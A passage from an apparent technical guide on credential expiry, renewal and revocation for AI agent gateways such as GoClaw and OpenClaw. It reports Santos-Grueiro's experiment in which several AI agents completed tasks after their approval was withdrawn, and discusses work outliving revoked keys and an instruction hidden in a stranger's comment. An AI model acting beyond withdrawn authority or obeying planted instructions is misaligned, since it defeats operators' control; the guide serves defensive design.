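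By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read, search and message the sessions of every other agent on the gateway. A client whose key grants access to one such agent may therefore be able to read everyone's transcripts, even if every scope check works. Plugins also run inside the gateway's process, with the same rights.

This position doesn't excuse missing checks, and the developers have fixed them. According to GitLab's entry on one of the chat commands, the flaw counted as a vulnerability because it broke OpenClaw's own distinction between write and admin, whether or not hostile operators shared the gateway. But after so many flaws of this kind in a few months, it would be unwise to rely on a scope check alone to separate two companies.

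With separate gateways, a missing check in one doesn't give access to the other. The gateways also need separate outbound credentials, because two gateways that use the same GitHub token can still damage the same repositories. Running a second gateway means configuring and updating another installation. GoClaw avoids that extra work by serving many customers from one server, but a missing check there could expose one customer to another.

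A team's build system, wall dashboard and on-call phone can reasonably share a gateway and rely on scopes. The support agent that answers customers through Slack should have its own gateway, because anyone who can message an agent can try to use its tools.

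## Expiry and renewal

The gateway checks that a key hasn't expired before it checks the key's scopes. It reads the expiry time from its own database or, if the key is a signed token, from the token itself.

### Stored times and signed times

A gateway could fetch the key's row and then compare the times in its own code, but an administrator might shorten the key's life between the two steps. GoClaw moved the test into the database query to prevent a race. With the table shown earlier, the query could be:

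```sql
SELECT owner_id, scopes FROM api_keys
WHERE key_hash = $1
  AND revoked_at IS NULL
  AND (expires_at IS NULL OR expires_at > now());
```

This returns a live key or nothing. It uses the database's clock, so gateways return the same result even if their own clocks differ.

However, the query checks whether a key has expired only when it runs. GoClaw caches each result in memory for five minutes and clears it early when an administrator creates or revokes a key, but not when a key expires. Unless the gateway also checks the key's expiry time when it uses a cached result, a key that expires at noon could work until almost 12:05. The simplest fix is to keep each result for five minutes or until the key expires, whichever comes first.

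A signed token carries its expiry time in a claim called `exp`, which each server compares with its own clock. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, lets servers allow for clock differences, usually of no more than a few minutes. A Rust library whose documentation Materialize hosts allows 60 seconds by default, which doubles the life of a one-minute token but adds less than 2% to that of a one-hour token. Bitbucket's *the iat claim and clock skew issues* points out that the standard has no specific rule for new tokens that appear to come from the future because a server's clock is slow.

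The `exp` claim is also optional. Apigee's *Why does VerifyJWT return success* describes a standard verification step that accepts a token with no expiry. The Rust library requires the claim unless the developer turns off this check, which is the better default.

Clients also need to know the expiry time so that they can renew before then. GitHub tells developers not to rely on the contents of its new signed installation tokens, so a client should save the expiry time that GitHub returns with the token.

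### Keys that nobody revokes

An administrator can revoke a leaked key only after somebody notices the leak. Expiry works even if nobody does.

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found in public code and confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64 percent still worked (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). The figure had been nearly 70 percent a year earlier, so about one in twelve of the surviving credentials stopped working during 2025. The share still working was higher for later leaks, at 66 percent for 2023, 70 percent for 2024 and 77 percent for 2025.

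These figures probably overstate how slowly people react to leaks. The 2022 sample includes only credentials that worked when GitGuardian first tested them, so keys revoked within minutes may be missing. Some keys in the sample may belong to abandoned test accounts. GitGuardian also sells tools for finding and managing secrets. But even with a generous correction, a great many keys would still have been working years after they leaked.

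Telling owners that their keys have leaked isn't always enough. After studying leaked private keys with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10 percent responded. One reason owners don't act is that replacing a key can break whatever depends on it. In data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through JavaScript packages and collected credentials, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A team that doesn't know where all the copies are may well decide to leave the key alone.

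Expiry forces the team to deal with all copies of a key by a known date. It also limits how long a thief can use a leaked key. If a key leaks at a random point in its lifetime, the thief has on average half that lifetime left to use it, or 45 days for a 90-day key.

That limit fails if the key can create other keys, as a GoClaw admin key can. npm, the JavaScript package registry that GitHub runs, had this problem with tokens that skip two-factor authentication. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), such tokens can no longer create tokens or add package maintainers. Those actions now require a person to pass a second check, such as a one-time code. An agent gateway could require the same check from a person before creating a key.

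### Lifetimes in use

npm has also shortened its tokens' lives considerably. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that new tokens with write access would last seven days by default instead of 30, and at most 90 days, where there had been no limit. Read-only tokens can still last much longer, as ApostropheCMS's *npm cheat sheet* explains. In December 2025, npm revoked all its older "classic" tokens and began giving developers who log in a two-hour session, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

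GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) announced that administrators can set a maximum lifetime of 1 to 366 days for personal access tokens. They can set a shorter limit for classic tokens than for fine-grained ones, which encourages people to switch to fine-grained tokens. According to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*, classic tokens need not expire without such a policy.

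Cloud credentials generally expire much sooner. AWS's *AssumeRole* describes temporary credentials for a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on. These credentials last an hour by default, and an hour is also the maximum if a program uses one role to take on another.

| Credential | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| AWS role session | 15 minutes to 12 hours, 1 hour by default |
| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour, fixed |
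| npm login session | 2 hours |
| npm token with write access | 7 days by default, 90 days at most |
| GitHub fine-grained personal token | 366 days at most by default |
| GoClaw key | Any number of seconds, or no expiry |
| GitHub classic personal token | No expiry required |

Services give the shortest lifetimes to credentials that a program can renew by itself, and allow weeks or months when a person has to copy each new key into a settings page.

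A new maximum lifetime also has to cover keys that already exist. According to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), npm changed the stored dates of write tokens due to expire after 3 February 2026 so that they would expire on that day. GitHub's policy for personal tokens instead stops tokens with too long a lifetime from accessing the organisation's resources. A gateway that stores expiry times can use either method. If it uses signed tokens, it can't change the date on a token it has already issued, so it would have to check the token against the new limit on each request.

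### Replacing a key without an outage

An ordinary API key can't renew itself. Platform & API Product Engineering's *Developer Platform*, a tutorial, recommends rotation with an overlap, during which the old and new keys both work. For the build system's key, the procedure could be:

1. Create a second key with the same scopes and a new expiry date.
2. Put it into the build system's settings and run a build.
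3. Watch the old key's date of last use for a day or two. If it changes, some other program still has a copy.
4. Revoke the old key.

The overlap between the old and new keys should be short because a thief can use the old key until the overlap ends. Rotation doesn't fix the cause of a leak. If a nightly script prints the key in the build log, it will print the new key the next time it runs.

### Refresh tokens

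OAuth automates renewal with two tokens. The client sends a short-lived access token with each request. When the access token expires, the client sends a longer-lived refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token.

Short-lived access tokens move the risk to the refresh token. IETF guidance on OAuth security from January 2025 calls refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent all the access a client has been granted. If both tokens are stored in one file, a one-hour access token gives very little protection, because a thief who copies the file can keep getting new access tokens after the first one expires.

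Using separate access and refresh tokens still helps when the two are kept in different places. The client sends an access token to every tool server it uses, and any of those servers could log it, but it sends the refresh token only to the authorization server. A gateway can keep the refresh token and give the agent's tools only access tokens.

GitHub Apps have a similar long-lived secret, the private key that an app uses to get one-hour installation tokens. A Haskell library on Hackage can replace these tokens from a background thread before they expire, and its example reads the private key from an environment variable. Any agent that can read that variable can get tokens itself, so renewal should run in a separate process that the agent can't inspect.

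The IETF guidance requires an extra defence for public clients, such as desktop programs, which can't keep a secret of their own. The authorization server must either tie the refresh token cryptographically to one client or replace it at each use. Replacement can expose a theft:

1. A thief copies refresh token A.
2. The real client uses A and receives B. The server cancels A but remembers that A and B belong together.
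3. The thief tries A. The server sees a cancelled token and revokes B as well.
4. The client has to ask its user for access again.

If the thief uses A first, the server detects the reuse when the client next tries to renew with A. The server can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it ends access for both. But if the client never runs again, perhaps because its owner has abandoned the project, the thief can keep renewing indefinitely without being detected. The guidance also recommends that unused refresh tokens expire, but that doesn't help here because the thief's renewals count as use. A fixed end date would end the thief's access regardless of renewals.

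Replacing refresh tokens can also cause false alarms. If two workers of the same agent share a refresh token and renew at the same moment, the slower one presents a cancelled token and both lose access. One process should therefore handle renewal for all the workers.

### What MCP requires

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit. Clients must not assume they will get a refresh token, because the authorization server decides whether to issue one. A client may ask for the scope `offline_access` if the authorization server lists it as supported. Tool servers should not demand that scope, since a tool works the same whether or not the client can renew its token.

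*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects these rules to agents that continue working long after the user's first request. None of the mechanisms are new, and company systems have supported offline access for years.

The same specification recommends that a client which needs another scope during a task request its earlier scopes again along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. Over a long task, though, the client's permissions can grow at each step and never shrink. If a refresh token preserves them, an agent that needed write access for one minute in the morning could still have it in the evening. Starting each task with a new, narrow grant avoids this.

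### Tasks that outlast their keys

The developer grossag (2024) reported that long software builds failed after an hour because their GitHub token had expired. A maintainer of the token tool confirmed that nobody can extend the token's lifetime. Agents run into the same limit, and their running times are harder to predict than those of builds.

The gateway can stop the task, renew the key or ask a person again.

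Stopping when the key expires is the safest way to limit access, but it can leave work half done. For example, an agent might have deleted the old release files but not yet uploaded the new ones. The gateway can reduce this risk by checking the key's remaining time before each step and refusing to start one that probably won't finish. The agent should also save its progress so a person can resume the task with a new key.

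Automatic renewal allows a task to continue, but it also lets a compromised agent keep its access. A one-hour key with unlimited renewal is in effect a permanent key. Renewal is safer if the gateway performs it, first checks that the task is still running and that its owner still has the necessary role, and stops renewing the key after a fixed total time. Each renewal then applies recent permission changes, which also limits the delay in revoking signed tokens.

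Asking a person to approve renewal suits powerful keys, but someone has to be available to answer. It also adds to the approval requests that people already tend to grant without reading. For a build agent that works at night, it makes sense to renew read access automatically and leave any deletion until morning, when someone can approve it.

If the client's own key expires two minutes after the build system sends a message, the agent may keep working for another hour with the gateway's outbound credentials. An operator who wants the work to stop when the key expires needs a gateway that rechecks the key at each tool call.

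### Authority when the effect becomes final

Even a check at each tool call can come too early, because a tool may take several seconds to prepare a change, and the key or approval can lapse before the change becomes permanent. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* therefore argues for checking authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent.

Santos-Grueiro also measured whether agents with better information could do without such a test. After the agent had begun a simulated service task, the owner withdrew an approval or changed a fact the approval depended on. The agents' instructions permitted changes only while the approval and its conditions held. The table counts runs in which an agent completed the task without valid authority, out of 36 unless stated otherwise. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests.

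| Model | No signal | Told of the change | Could look it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Notifying agents of a change in their authority worked far better than giving them a tool to check for one, mainly because most models seldom used the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Qwen never did. The tasks were synthetic, and each ran once per condition, so small differences between models mean little. Still, it seems worth telling an agent when its authority will end. This is easy with expiry because the gateway knows the time in advance.

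A notice doesn't help if the change comes after the agent last checks. In another test, software rechecked the approval just before writing. This caught approvals the owner had already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn between the check and the write.

If one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, they can't easily check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a single-use permit for the exact action with its own short expiry. The approval service issues the reservation, and the other service uses it up in the same step as the change. If the reservation lasts *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of a common time, the change happens at most *τ* + 2*ε* after issue. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. If the owner withdraws the approval during that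 second, the change will still go through.

In the experiments, when 16 workers shared one client process, almost no reservation lasting 100 milliseconds was used in time, because the typical delay before use was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds. In cloud tests with that arrangement, about 96 percent of changes to separate records succeeded within the 100-millisecond lifetime. An operator whose keys keep expiring too soon should therefore look for delays in the client before choosing a longer lifetime.

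### Choosing a lifetime

Three durations are enough for a practical rule:

- *T* is the longest a normal task takes, including time spent waiting in a queue.
- *R* is the shortest interval at which a person or program will reliably replace the key.
- *P* is the longest the operator could tolerate a thief using the key unnoticed. The more the key can do, the shorter this should be.

The key's lifetime should be the longer of *T* and *R*, as long as that is no more than *P*. If a program can renew the key during a task, the operator can ignore *T*. If the lifetime would exceed *P*, the operator should automate renewal, split the task or remove some of the key's powers.

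In the project with the nightly build, the build system's gateway key can only message the build agent, and a task takes up to 90 minutes. Somebody has to paste each new key into the build system by hand, realistically once a month, so *R* is 30 days. The agent can read one repository and write issues, and the operator accepts a *P* of 30 days. The key therefore lasts 30 days. If the agent could also publish releases, the operator might accept a *P* of only one day, and the build system would need to fetch its keys automatically.

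The agent's GitHub token lasts an hour, but the task takes 90 minutes. The gateway therefore renews the token after 50 minutes and stops renewing it once the task has run for two hours. GitHub lets the gateway restrict each token to chosen repositories and permissions, so every renewed token can stay limited to the one repository.

The script that deploys new gateway settings needs an admin key for about ten minutes, so *P* should be very short. An administrator creates a 15-minute key before each deployment, which in GoClaw means entering a lifetime of 900 seconds.

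## Revocation and how long it takes

An administrator revokes a key to disable it before it expires, usually because it has leaked or is no longer needed. The revocation delay is the time from revocation until the last server stops accepting the key. It can be a few milliseconds or more than 20 minutes, depending mainly on whether the servers check a current record, a cached copy or only the token itself.

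### Marking the row

A key with a row in the gateway's database takes four steps to revoke:

1. An administrator sends the gateway the key's ID. Nobody needs the secret itself.
2. The gateway writes the current time into the row's `revoked_at` field.
3. It tells every server to drop its cached copy of the row.
4. The next request with the key finds no live row, and the gateway returns a 401.

The gateway should keep a key's row after revocation, because the logs identify the key by its ID and an investigator will want to know its name, owner and scopes.

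### GoClaw's five-minute cache

When an administrator revokes a key, GoClaw marks the key's row as revoked and broadcasts a `cache.invalidate` message. Every active request handler then clears its five-minute cache of lookup results. According to GoClaw's documentation, revocation therefore takes effect immediately.

According to the troubleshooting table on the same page, a key can still show `revoked: false` after revocation because the cache hasn't expired, and the operator should wait up to five minutes or restart the gateway. This is about what the key list displays, so it doesn't prove that the gateway still accepts the key. But if the message that clears the cache always worked, no old entry should remain, so it is prudent to plan for a five-minute delay.

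If a server caches a key lookup for five minutes, a client that makes 10 calls a second could make 10 × 300 = 3,000 calls after an administrator revokes the key. The average would be about half that, since the cached entry is usually partway through its five minutes at revocation. With several servers, the key still works on at least one of them until the last cache expires. If ten servers looked up the key at unrelated times, that takes an average of 300 × 10/11, or about 273 seconds.

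These figures hold if the five minutes run from the lookup. If each use of the key restarted the five minutes, a thief could keep a revoked key working indefinitely by using it often enough.

A clearing message can fail if a server is disconnected when the message goes out, or if the message never leaves the process that sent it. *Source code for app.services.apikey_cache_backend*, from an open-source web application, describes a setup where each worker process has its own cache, so a revocation reaches only the worker that handled it. The other workers keep accepting the key until their cached entries expire. The application's alternative is one cache that all workers share.

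Bad timing can also defeat a message that arrives:

1. A server reads the key's row, which is still active.
2. An administrator revokes the key, and the server clears its cache.
3. The server stores the result of its earlier read in the cache it has just cleared.

The revoked key then works for another five minutes on that server. To prevent this, the server can count how many times it has cleared the cache and discard any result whose lookup began before the latest clearing.

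A shorter cache lifetime is a simpler safeguard and adds little database load. At 10 calls a second, a five-minute cache needs one lookup per 3,000 calls, and a ten-second cache needs one per 100. Both avoid at least 99 percent of lookups, but the ten-second cache cuts the maximum number of calls a revoked key can still make from 3,000 to 100. The gateway can also skip the cache for admin and approval requests, which are rare and do the most damage.

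GoClaw also caches unrecognised keys, so that a client repeatedly sending a mistyped key doesn't cause a database lookup each time. It caps this cache at 10,000 entries because an attacker could otherwise fill the memory with invented keys. The cache doesn't protect the database from such an attack, since every invented key is new and needs its own lookup, so protecting the database requires a limit on failed attempts.

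Administrators also need to know whether the caches were cleared. The search engine Elasticsearch has a command for clearing cached keys, described in Elastic's *Clear the API key cache*, that returns the number of servers that succeeded and the number that failed. GoClaw's response to a revocation contains only the status "revoked".

### Signed tokens

Marking a token as revoked in a database has no effect on a server that checks only the token's signature and expiry time. The operator can give tokens a short life, distribute a deny list or make the server check tokens with the issuer.

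The issuer can end access by letting a short-lived token expire instead of renewing it. A ten-minute token stops working within ten minutes, plus any allowance for clock differences. The operator also has to revoke the refresh token, or the client will use it to fetch a new access token.

A deny list contains the identifiers of revoked tokens, and each server checks it after verifying a token's signature. The list stays short because each entry can be deleted once its token would have expired. With one-hour tokens and 1,000 revocations a day, it holds about 42 entries. To revoke all of an account's tokens, the issuer can include the account's version number in each token and then raise the account's number. Servers then refuse any token with a lower number.

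The operator has to decide what servers should do when they can't update their list of revoked tokens. If they keep accepting tokens, they may accept a revoked one, but if they refuse every request, a fault in the list stops all work. An agent gateway could reasonably continue to serve read requests and refuse the rest.

An online check gives the most current status of a token. OAuth's introspection standard, RFC 7662, lets a server send a token to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active and can add its scopes and expiry time. This adds a network call to each request and makes the server depend on the issuer. Caching the replies reduces the number of calls, but the server may then accept a revoked token until the cached reply expires.

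Under RFC 7009, OAuth's revocation standard, a client sends a token it no longer needs to the authorization server, which checks that the token belongs to that client and cancels it. If the token is a refresh token and the server supports revoking access tokens, it should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant. However, a tool server that only verifies signatures can't detect that a token has been revoked.

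The OpenID Foundation designed its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile to close that gap. Services subscribe to an issuer's events, and the issuer sends them a signed message when, for example, it ends a session or a user's credentials change. This message works like GoClaw's clearing message, but between organisations. A service can miss this message too, so its tokens should still expire soon.

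In an emergency, the issuer can replace its signing key. Once servers stop trusting the old key, they reject every token it signed, including those of uncompromised clients.

### Delays at large providers

A large provider runs servers around the world, and a change reaches some of them later than others. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* recommends verifying that a permission change has spread before production work depends on it.

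In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured the revocation delay at Google. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until no valid response had come back for several minutes. The last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another, so a thief whose request is refused may succeed by trying again. In a second test, requests from a machine in Asia had a median success rate of 22 percent, compared with about 49 percent from the United States and Europe.

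Two other kinds of Google key stopped working much faster, so Google's size doesn't explain the delay. Google told users in the deletion dialog that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", but reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may have changed since.

Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* reports a delay of about four seconds before changes to AWS credentials and permissions take effect. That is too short for a person to exploit, but long enough for a script. AWS has since blocked the use of deleted keys to create new ones, though Agavriloae reports that the delay still affects other changes.

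The table includes both delays that companies state and delays that people measured. The last column is the number of requests a thief could attempt at 10 a second. For Google API keys, many of those attempts would fail.

| Credential | Revocation delay | Basis | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | Ten trials by Leon | 4,800 to 13,800 |
| GoClaw key | Up to 5 minutes if the clearing message fails | Cache lifetime | 3,000 |
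| Key on Apigee, Google's API gateway | About 3 minutes | Tests by a forum user | 1,800 |
| Newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Test by Leon | 600 |
| agent.ceo key | Under 1 minute | Company's statement | 600 |
| Google service-account key | About 5 seconds | Test by Leon | 50 |
| AWS credentials | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae | 40 |

The Apigee figure comes from a forum reply to Nathan Aw. According to the reply, a server that has never seen the key checks the database and refuses the key immediately, while the other servers refuse it only after their caches expire. The figure for agent.ceo, a platform for running agents, comes from its *API Keys* page.

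Small providers can also have delays in revocation, and these can be fixed. CarsXE announced in *Instant API Key Revocation* (2026) that revoked keys would stop working immediately. Previously, they might have kept working until a cache entry expired.

### Work that outlives the key

Even immediate revocation only stops new requests. As with expiry, an agent already started with the key can keep working, using the gateway's outbound credentials.

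Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an action that completes after the token is revoked. The controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the local process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from that process, and a remote worker picks it up and completes the action. Confirmation of a cancellation is weak evidence that work has stopped, since both MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol treat cancellation as a request that the remote side tries to carry out.

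To stop such work, the gateway has to record which key started it:

| What remains | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|
| Open connection, where the gateway checked the key only at the start | Close it |
| Agent run in progress | Cancel it, and recheck the key before each tool call |
| Queued job | Check the key again when the job starts |
| Scheduled job | Disable it, or have another person take it over |
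| Sub-agent | Stop it along with the run that started it |
| Key that the revoked key created | Revoke it too |

Zhu and Wang propose a more general mechanism based on numbered periods, which they call epochs. Every task is labelled with the epoch in which somebody authorised it. Revocation ends the current epoch, and each service that can make an effect final installs a "fence" that blocks work from that epoch. A message from the old epoch that has waited in a queue for an hour therefore fails at the last step, even if nobody knew it was there.

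In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action the agent had scheduled before the shutdown went through in three runs without a fence. It was refused in two runs with a fence, one run after a restart and one with an outdated process. The method depends on the provider's cooperation, but the tests used no outside providers. If a service offers no fence, status query, expiry or final receipt, Zhu and Wang require the result to be "indeterminate" and don't let a timeout change it to a success.

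Revoking a key cannot undo effects that are already final, such as a sent email or a thief's copy of a transcript. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost.

### Role changes in OpenClaw

OpenClaw does more than most gateways to stop work that a user submitted before losing a grant. Suppose Maya, the maintainer, has an agent running and another message waiting behind it when an administrator removes her write grant. The gateway closes her connection and revokes the work it has retained or delegated for her. If the administrator restores the grant an hour later, that work stays revoked and Maya has to send her message again.

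This is the right choice. The administrator may have removed the grant because someone else was using Maya's account, and if restoring the grant revived the queue, the intruder's waiting messages would run too. OpenClaw applies the same rule when an administrator withdraws a role's access to restricted model programs. Queued, retained and recovered work can't use the withdrawn permission.

The documentation lists several exceptions:

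- A run that the gateway has already admitted keeps its normal course, so it may finish. An administrator who suspects an intruder should stop it explicitly.
- Changes to identity grants don't affect paired nodes, HTTP requests or clients without a verified identity, because none of these use such grants.
- If the operator has switched off live reloading of the settings, edits to them have no effect until it resumes.
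- Work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can continue in one limited case. If a role has no model policy and certain hooks are unavailable, input that the gateway accepted earlier and mixed with other people's work may proceed under the receiver's authority after its sender loses access.

### Cascading revocation

If a stolen admin key has created other keys, revoking it must revoke those as well. The key table shown earlier has an owner but no record of the key that created each row. With an extra column, `created_by_key`, one query can revoke the whole family:

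```sql
WITH RECURSIVE family AS (
  SELECT id FROM api_keys WHERE id = $1
  UNION
  SELECT k.id FROM api_keys k
  JOIN family f ON k.created_by_key = f.id
)
UPDATE api_keys SET revoked_at = now()
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM family) AND revoked_at IS NULL;
```

The thief might create another key while this query runs or before every cache has cleared, so the administrator should run the query again after the revocation delay has passed.

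Revoking the whole family of keys removes too much access when no key has been stolen. Suppose the build agent and the support agent both delegate work to a search agent, and an administrator withdraws the build agent's permission to do so. A simple cascading revocation would disable the search agent for the support agent too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose authority. Let *G* be the graph of all delegations and *reach*(*G*) the agents that a chain of delegations connects to a trusted starting point. Withdrawing delegation *e* should then disable exactly

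*reach*(*G*) \ *reach*(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents for which every chain used *e*. The search agent isn't one of them, because the support agent's delegation still reaches it. The rule assumes that one valid chain is enough, so it doesn't suit agents that need approval from several parties.

If the administrator withdraws both delegations together, the software has to remove both before it computes what authority is left. If it instead computes the effect of each withdrawal as though the other delegation were still in place, neither appears to disable the search agent, and the agent wrongly keeps its authority.

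Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in the agent framework LangGraph, with 20 runs of each. Thirteen of the 25 had an agent with more than one source of authority. The rule kept shared agents active in all 320 cases where a simple cascade would have cut them off despite their valid authority. Eight combinations shared agents across organisations. In that situation, a cascade that stops at one organisation's boundary can leave agents active when they should have lost their authority. The researchers chose the workflows, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

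When a shared agent loses one authority but keeps another, it should drop its tasks under the withdrawn authority. Zhu and Wang point out that a task begun under that authority could otherwise continue under the remaining one. The search agent should drop the build agent's queued searches and carry on with the support agent's.

### Revocation without a human

A thief can find a key in a public repository within minutes, even when no administrator is awake to revoke it. Cloudflare automatically revokes tokens that GitHub finds in public repositories. Hutchings and colleagues explain that Cloudflare then emails the owner, who can create a new token. When GitHub finds a token in a private repository, it only notifies the user. Fewer people can see a token there, so an unexpected outage may do more harm than a short delay in revoking it.

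A gateway can safely accept reports of leaked keys, even from strangers. It hashes the reported string, looks for a row with that hash, and ignores the report if there is none. A malicious reporter can't shut down a key without having the whole key, and a key in that person's hands needs revoking anyway.

Leaked keys from self-hosted gateways are also harder to report. The prefix `goclaw_` identifies the software but not the installation, so a scanner that finds such a key can't determine which server to notify. Either the operator has to scan the team's own repositories, or the key format would have to include an address for reports.

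*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an Open Revocable Key Standard, which aims to have every leaked credential revoked or in the process of being revoked within 60 seconds of the leak's discovery. The 60 seconds don't include the time before anyone finds the leak, which can be far longer.

### One key per client

An administrator will hesitate to revoke a key if nobody knows what will break. In October 2026 the hosting company Railway disclosed a security incident that may have exposed customers' Google Cloud keys. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) notes that disabling a Google service account can stop access immediately but interrupts every workload that uses the account.

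When each client has its own key, revoking a key on a false alarm causes only one short outage. The administrator can revoke the wall dashboard's key on a weak suspicion of a leak, and the nightly build still runs. If ten clients share a key, the administrator will probably wait for proof, which gives a thief more time to use it. agent.ceo also recommends separate keys for a company's accounting connector and its build system.

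Each copy of a system should also have its own key. A build system that runs on three machines should have three keys, so that the logs show which machine leaked its key and the other two can keep working after that key is revoked.

### What to do after a suspected leak

A planned rotation starts with the new key, but after a suspected leak the administrator should revoke the old key first.

1. **Identify the key.** Find its row by the visible characters and note the time. Don't paste the whole key into a ticket or an agent's chat, which would only create more copies.

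2. **Block it.** At the gateway, revoke the key. At AWS, Agavriloae recommends first denying all actions through a policy for the whole organisation, which the attacker can't edit, and only then deleting keys and ending sessions. Deleting the key alone isn't enough there, because sessions created from a key can survive its deactivation, according to CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation*.

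3. **Stop what it started.** Revoke the keys it created and close its connections. Cancel its agent runs, queued jobs and scheduled jobs, along with any devices it paired and standing approvals it gave.

4. **Check that it is dead.** Send a harmless request with the old key to each server until all of them refuse it, and keep checking until the known delay has passed. For a Google API key, Leon advises allowing 30 minutes.

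5. **Read the logs.** Start from the earliest time the key could have leaked and continue to the last request that any server accepted, which may be well after the revocation. Rapid7 recommends looking for logins from unusual places and removing unknown users. Google's usage graph groups requests from all deleted keys under one label, so it may not show which key somebody tried.

6. **Replace exposed outbound credentials.** If the key could read transcripts or logs, assume that the thief has any password or token they contained. If it could message an agent, include the credentials that the agent could read.

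7. **Fix the leak and issue a new key.** Look in scripts, templates and automation tools, where credentials are hard to discover and can allow long-term access, as CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, warned after reports of a possible breach at Oracle. Then restart the client, since a running program may still have the old key in memory.

8. **Tell the people affected what to do about each credential.** A notice from Cypress, a software-testing company, after an incident in August 2026 is a good model. Cypress had already revoked sign-in authorisations, so customers needed to do nothing about those. Its record keys were unaffected, but customers who had put secrets in build parameters or test data had to replace them immediately.

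## Issuing narrower keys for a task or a sub-agent

An agent that holds only the permissions its current task needs can do less harm and leaves less to revoke afterwards. But different tasks need different permissions. Suppose the build agent gets 100 requests a month. In 90 it has to find the cause of a failure and report it, in eight it also has to fix the code, and in two it has to publish a release. A fixed key that covers all of these tasks is too broad for at least 98 of them, while one that only allows reading and reporting is too narrow for ten.

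Describing tasks better in advance helps only a little. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it may learn which file or tool it needs only after seeing some results. Scopes are also coarse. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), an OAuth scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, rather than the particular transfer a user asked for.

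Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which a system can limit an agent to what it needs: the tools it can see, whether the current step requires the tool it picked, the arguments it passes, how much data it gets back, and what it hands to a sub-agent.

### Widening a token in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a client start with few scopes and ask for more when a call fails. This takes five steps under the July 2026 specification.

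1. The client calls a tool with a token that has, say, only `logs:read`.
2. The tool server refuses with a 403 and names the scopes that this call needs:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="issues:write"
```

3. The client combines these scopes with the ones it requested earlier.
4. It asks the authorization server for a new token with the combined set. The authorization server may ask the user to agree.
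5. It repeats the call with the new token. If the call still fails after a few attempts, the client should treat the refusal as permanent.

The server should name all the missing scopes at once, since otherwise the user might have to approve several requests for one call. A client that acts for a user should try to obtain the missing scopes. A client that acts on its own behalf, such as a nightly build system, may abandon the call instead.

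A client's first token can already be too broad. If the server doesn't specify which scopes the first request needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list should contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, but if a developer lists every scope the server supports, each such client gets a token with all of them.

The third step makes permissions accumulate. Suppose the build agent works through one long task:

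| Step | New scope | Token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the build log | `logs:read` | `logs:read` |
| Report the failure | `issues:write` | `logs:read`, `issues:write` |
| Fix the code | `code:write` | `logs:read`, `issues:write`, `code:write` |
| Read a stranger's comment on the report | `issues:read` | All four |

The agent reads the stranger's comment when its token has the broadest permissions. If it had read the comment first, its token would have been read-only when it encountered an instruction hidden there.

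Keeping the earlier scopes is recommended but not required. A gateway acting as the client could use the wider token for a single call, discard it and return to the narrow one. It would then have to request `code:write` again for the next fix, which adds another round trip and possibly another prompt.

### Narrowing a token with macaroons

If a build agent starts a sub-agent to read a long log, the sub-agent should get less access than the build agent has. In OAuth, as *AIP* (2026) notes, only the authorization server can narrow a token's scopes, so the build agent can't issue a narrower token by itself.

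*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for a program to share part of its access with another program. It can forward the other program's requests, ask the issuer for a narrower credential, or derive one from its own. The paper's design for the third way is the macaroon, a token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but can't remove them.

The server that issues a macaroon keeps a secret root key *K*. It computes an HMAC of the token's identifier under *K*, and each caveat then gets an HMAC whose key is the previous result:

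```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "build-812")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = shop")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 15:00")        the build agent's token ends here
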